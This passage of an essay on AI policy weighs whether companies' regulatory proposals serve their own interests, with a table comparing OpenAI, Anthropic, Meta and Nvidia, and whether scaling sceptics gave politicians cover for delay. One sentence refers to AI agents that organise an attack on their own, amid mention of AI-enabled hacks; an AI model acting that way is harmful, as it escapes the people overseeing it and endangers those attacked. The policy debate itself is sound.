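Marcus sometimes agrees with a company's warning. In October, Jason Clinton of Anthropic warned that the wave of hacks would get much worse before it got better. The head of Salesforce called it a "code red", and Marcus wrote that both were right. A week later, Mowshowitz noted that security testers had carried out most of the important break-ins so far, so there had been no major damage. A warning like Clinton's is easier to judge than one about extinction, because outsiders can count the attacks over the next year or two.

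### Whether the companies want rules that suit them

The suspicion of regulatory capture has more support, though it applies to companies that oppose rules as well as those that ask for them.

| Company | What it has asked for | How this suits the company | What fits the charge less well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | One national framework, with mandatory rules since September 2026 | A single law could replace many state laws | The rules would apply to OpenAI's own models first |
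| Anthropic | State transparency laws, a slower pace, its own federal bill | It sells itself as the careful company, and a slower pace helps whoever is ahead | SB 53, which it endorsed, has lighter duties for smaller rivals |
| Meta | Few new rules, especially from states | It can release models with less outside review | It agreed to face the Council without a threat of subpoena |
| Nvidia | No patchwork of state rules | It sells chips to nearly everybody, so slower training could reduce sales | It signed the accord |

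A rule can be good even when a company stands to gain from it. Seat belts were a good idea whether or not Volvo profited from them. Two more useful questions are whether a proposal would burden the company's rivals more than the company itself, and whether the company would control its own inspectors.

Transparency laws with a high revenue threshold do well on the first test because they spare start-ups. A coordinated slowdown does worse, because if the leading companies agreed to hold development at its present level, a company a year behind would have to agree to stay there or refuse and face public criticism. Amodei's proposal could have that effect even if it is sincere and necessary, so the public needs someone other than the leading companies to set the pace.

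The accord does poorly on the second test because it largely lets the companies police themselves. Turner raised a similar objection to Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body. He said he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for Google's deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while its policy staff were still reviewing them. Turner has a grievance against Google, his former employer, but his account illustrates why people doubt that internal checks will hold when a large contract is at stake.

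Most of the companies' requests concern the most advanced models. A law limited to those models would not address many of the harms on Marcus's list, which cheaper models can also cause. That gap may matter more to the public than any advantage one AI company gains over another.

### Whether the sceptics encouraged delay

Critics of scaling are themselves accused of giving politicians an excuse to do nothing, by predicting for years that scaling would stop producing progress. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, comes close to making this accusation in *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That’s Already Here* (Levine, 2026). He recalls that sceptics used to claim that AI was "just hype", and worries that people have jumped from disbelief to alarm without preparing for the ordinary disruption in between, though he doesn't blame anybody for the delay.

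The best evidence for the charge is that White House advisers cited the disappointment over GPT-5 when they dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. LeCun also said for years that fears of losing control of AI were imaginary, and he used this to argue against SB 1047. Anyone who believed him had less reason to prepare for AI agents that organise an attack on their own.

The charge is much weaker against Marcus, who asked for a new agency at a 2023 Senate hearing and supported SB 1047. He also told the senators that AGI might be 50 years away, which would not have made them more worried about it. But Altman called for licences at the same hearing, and Congress didn't enact those either.

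Supporters of the campaign against state laws also argued nearly the opposite of the sceptics' view. They said that AI was so important, and progress so fast, that America must not slow down while China continued. At the New York hearing, Kokotajlo answered that America should stop its own companies from risking people's lives even if China might later do the same. Someone who expects language models to stall should find the race with China less urgent, and so have less reason to give up safety rules for it.
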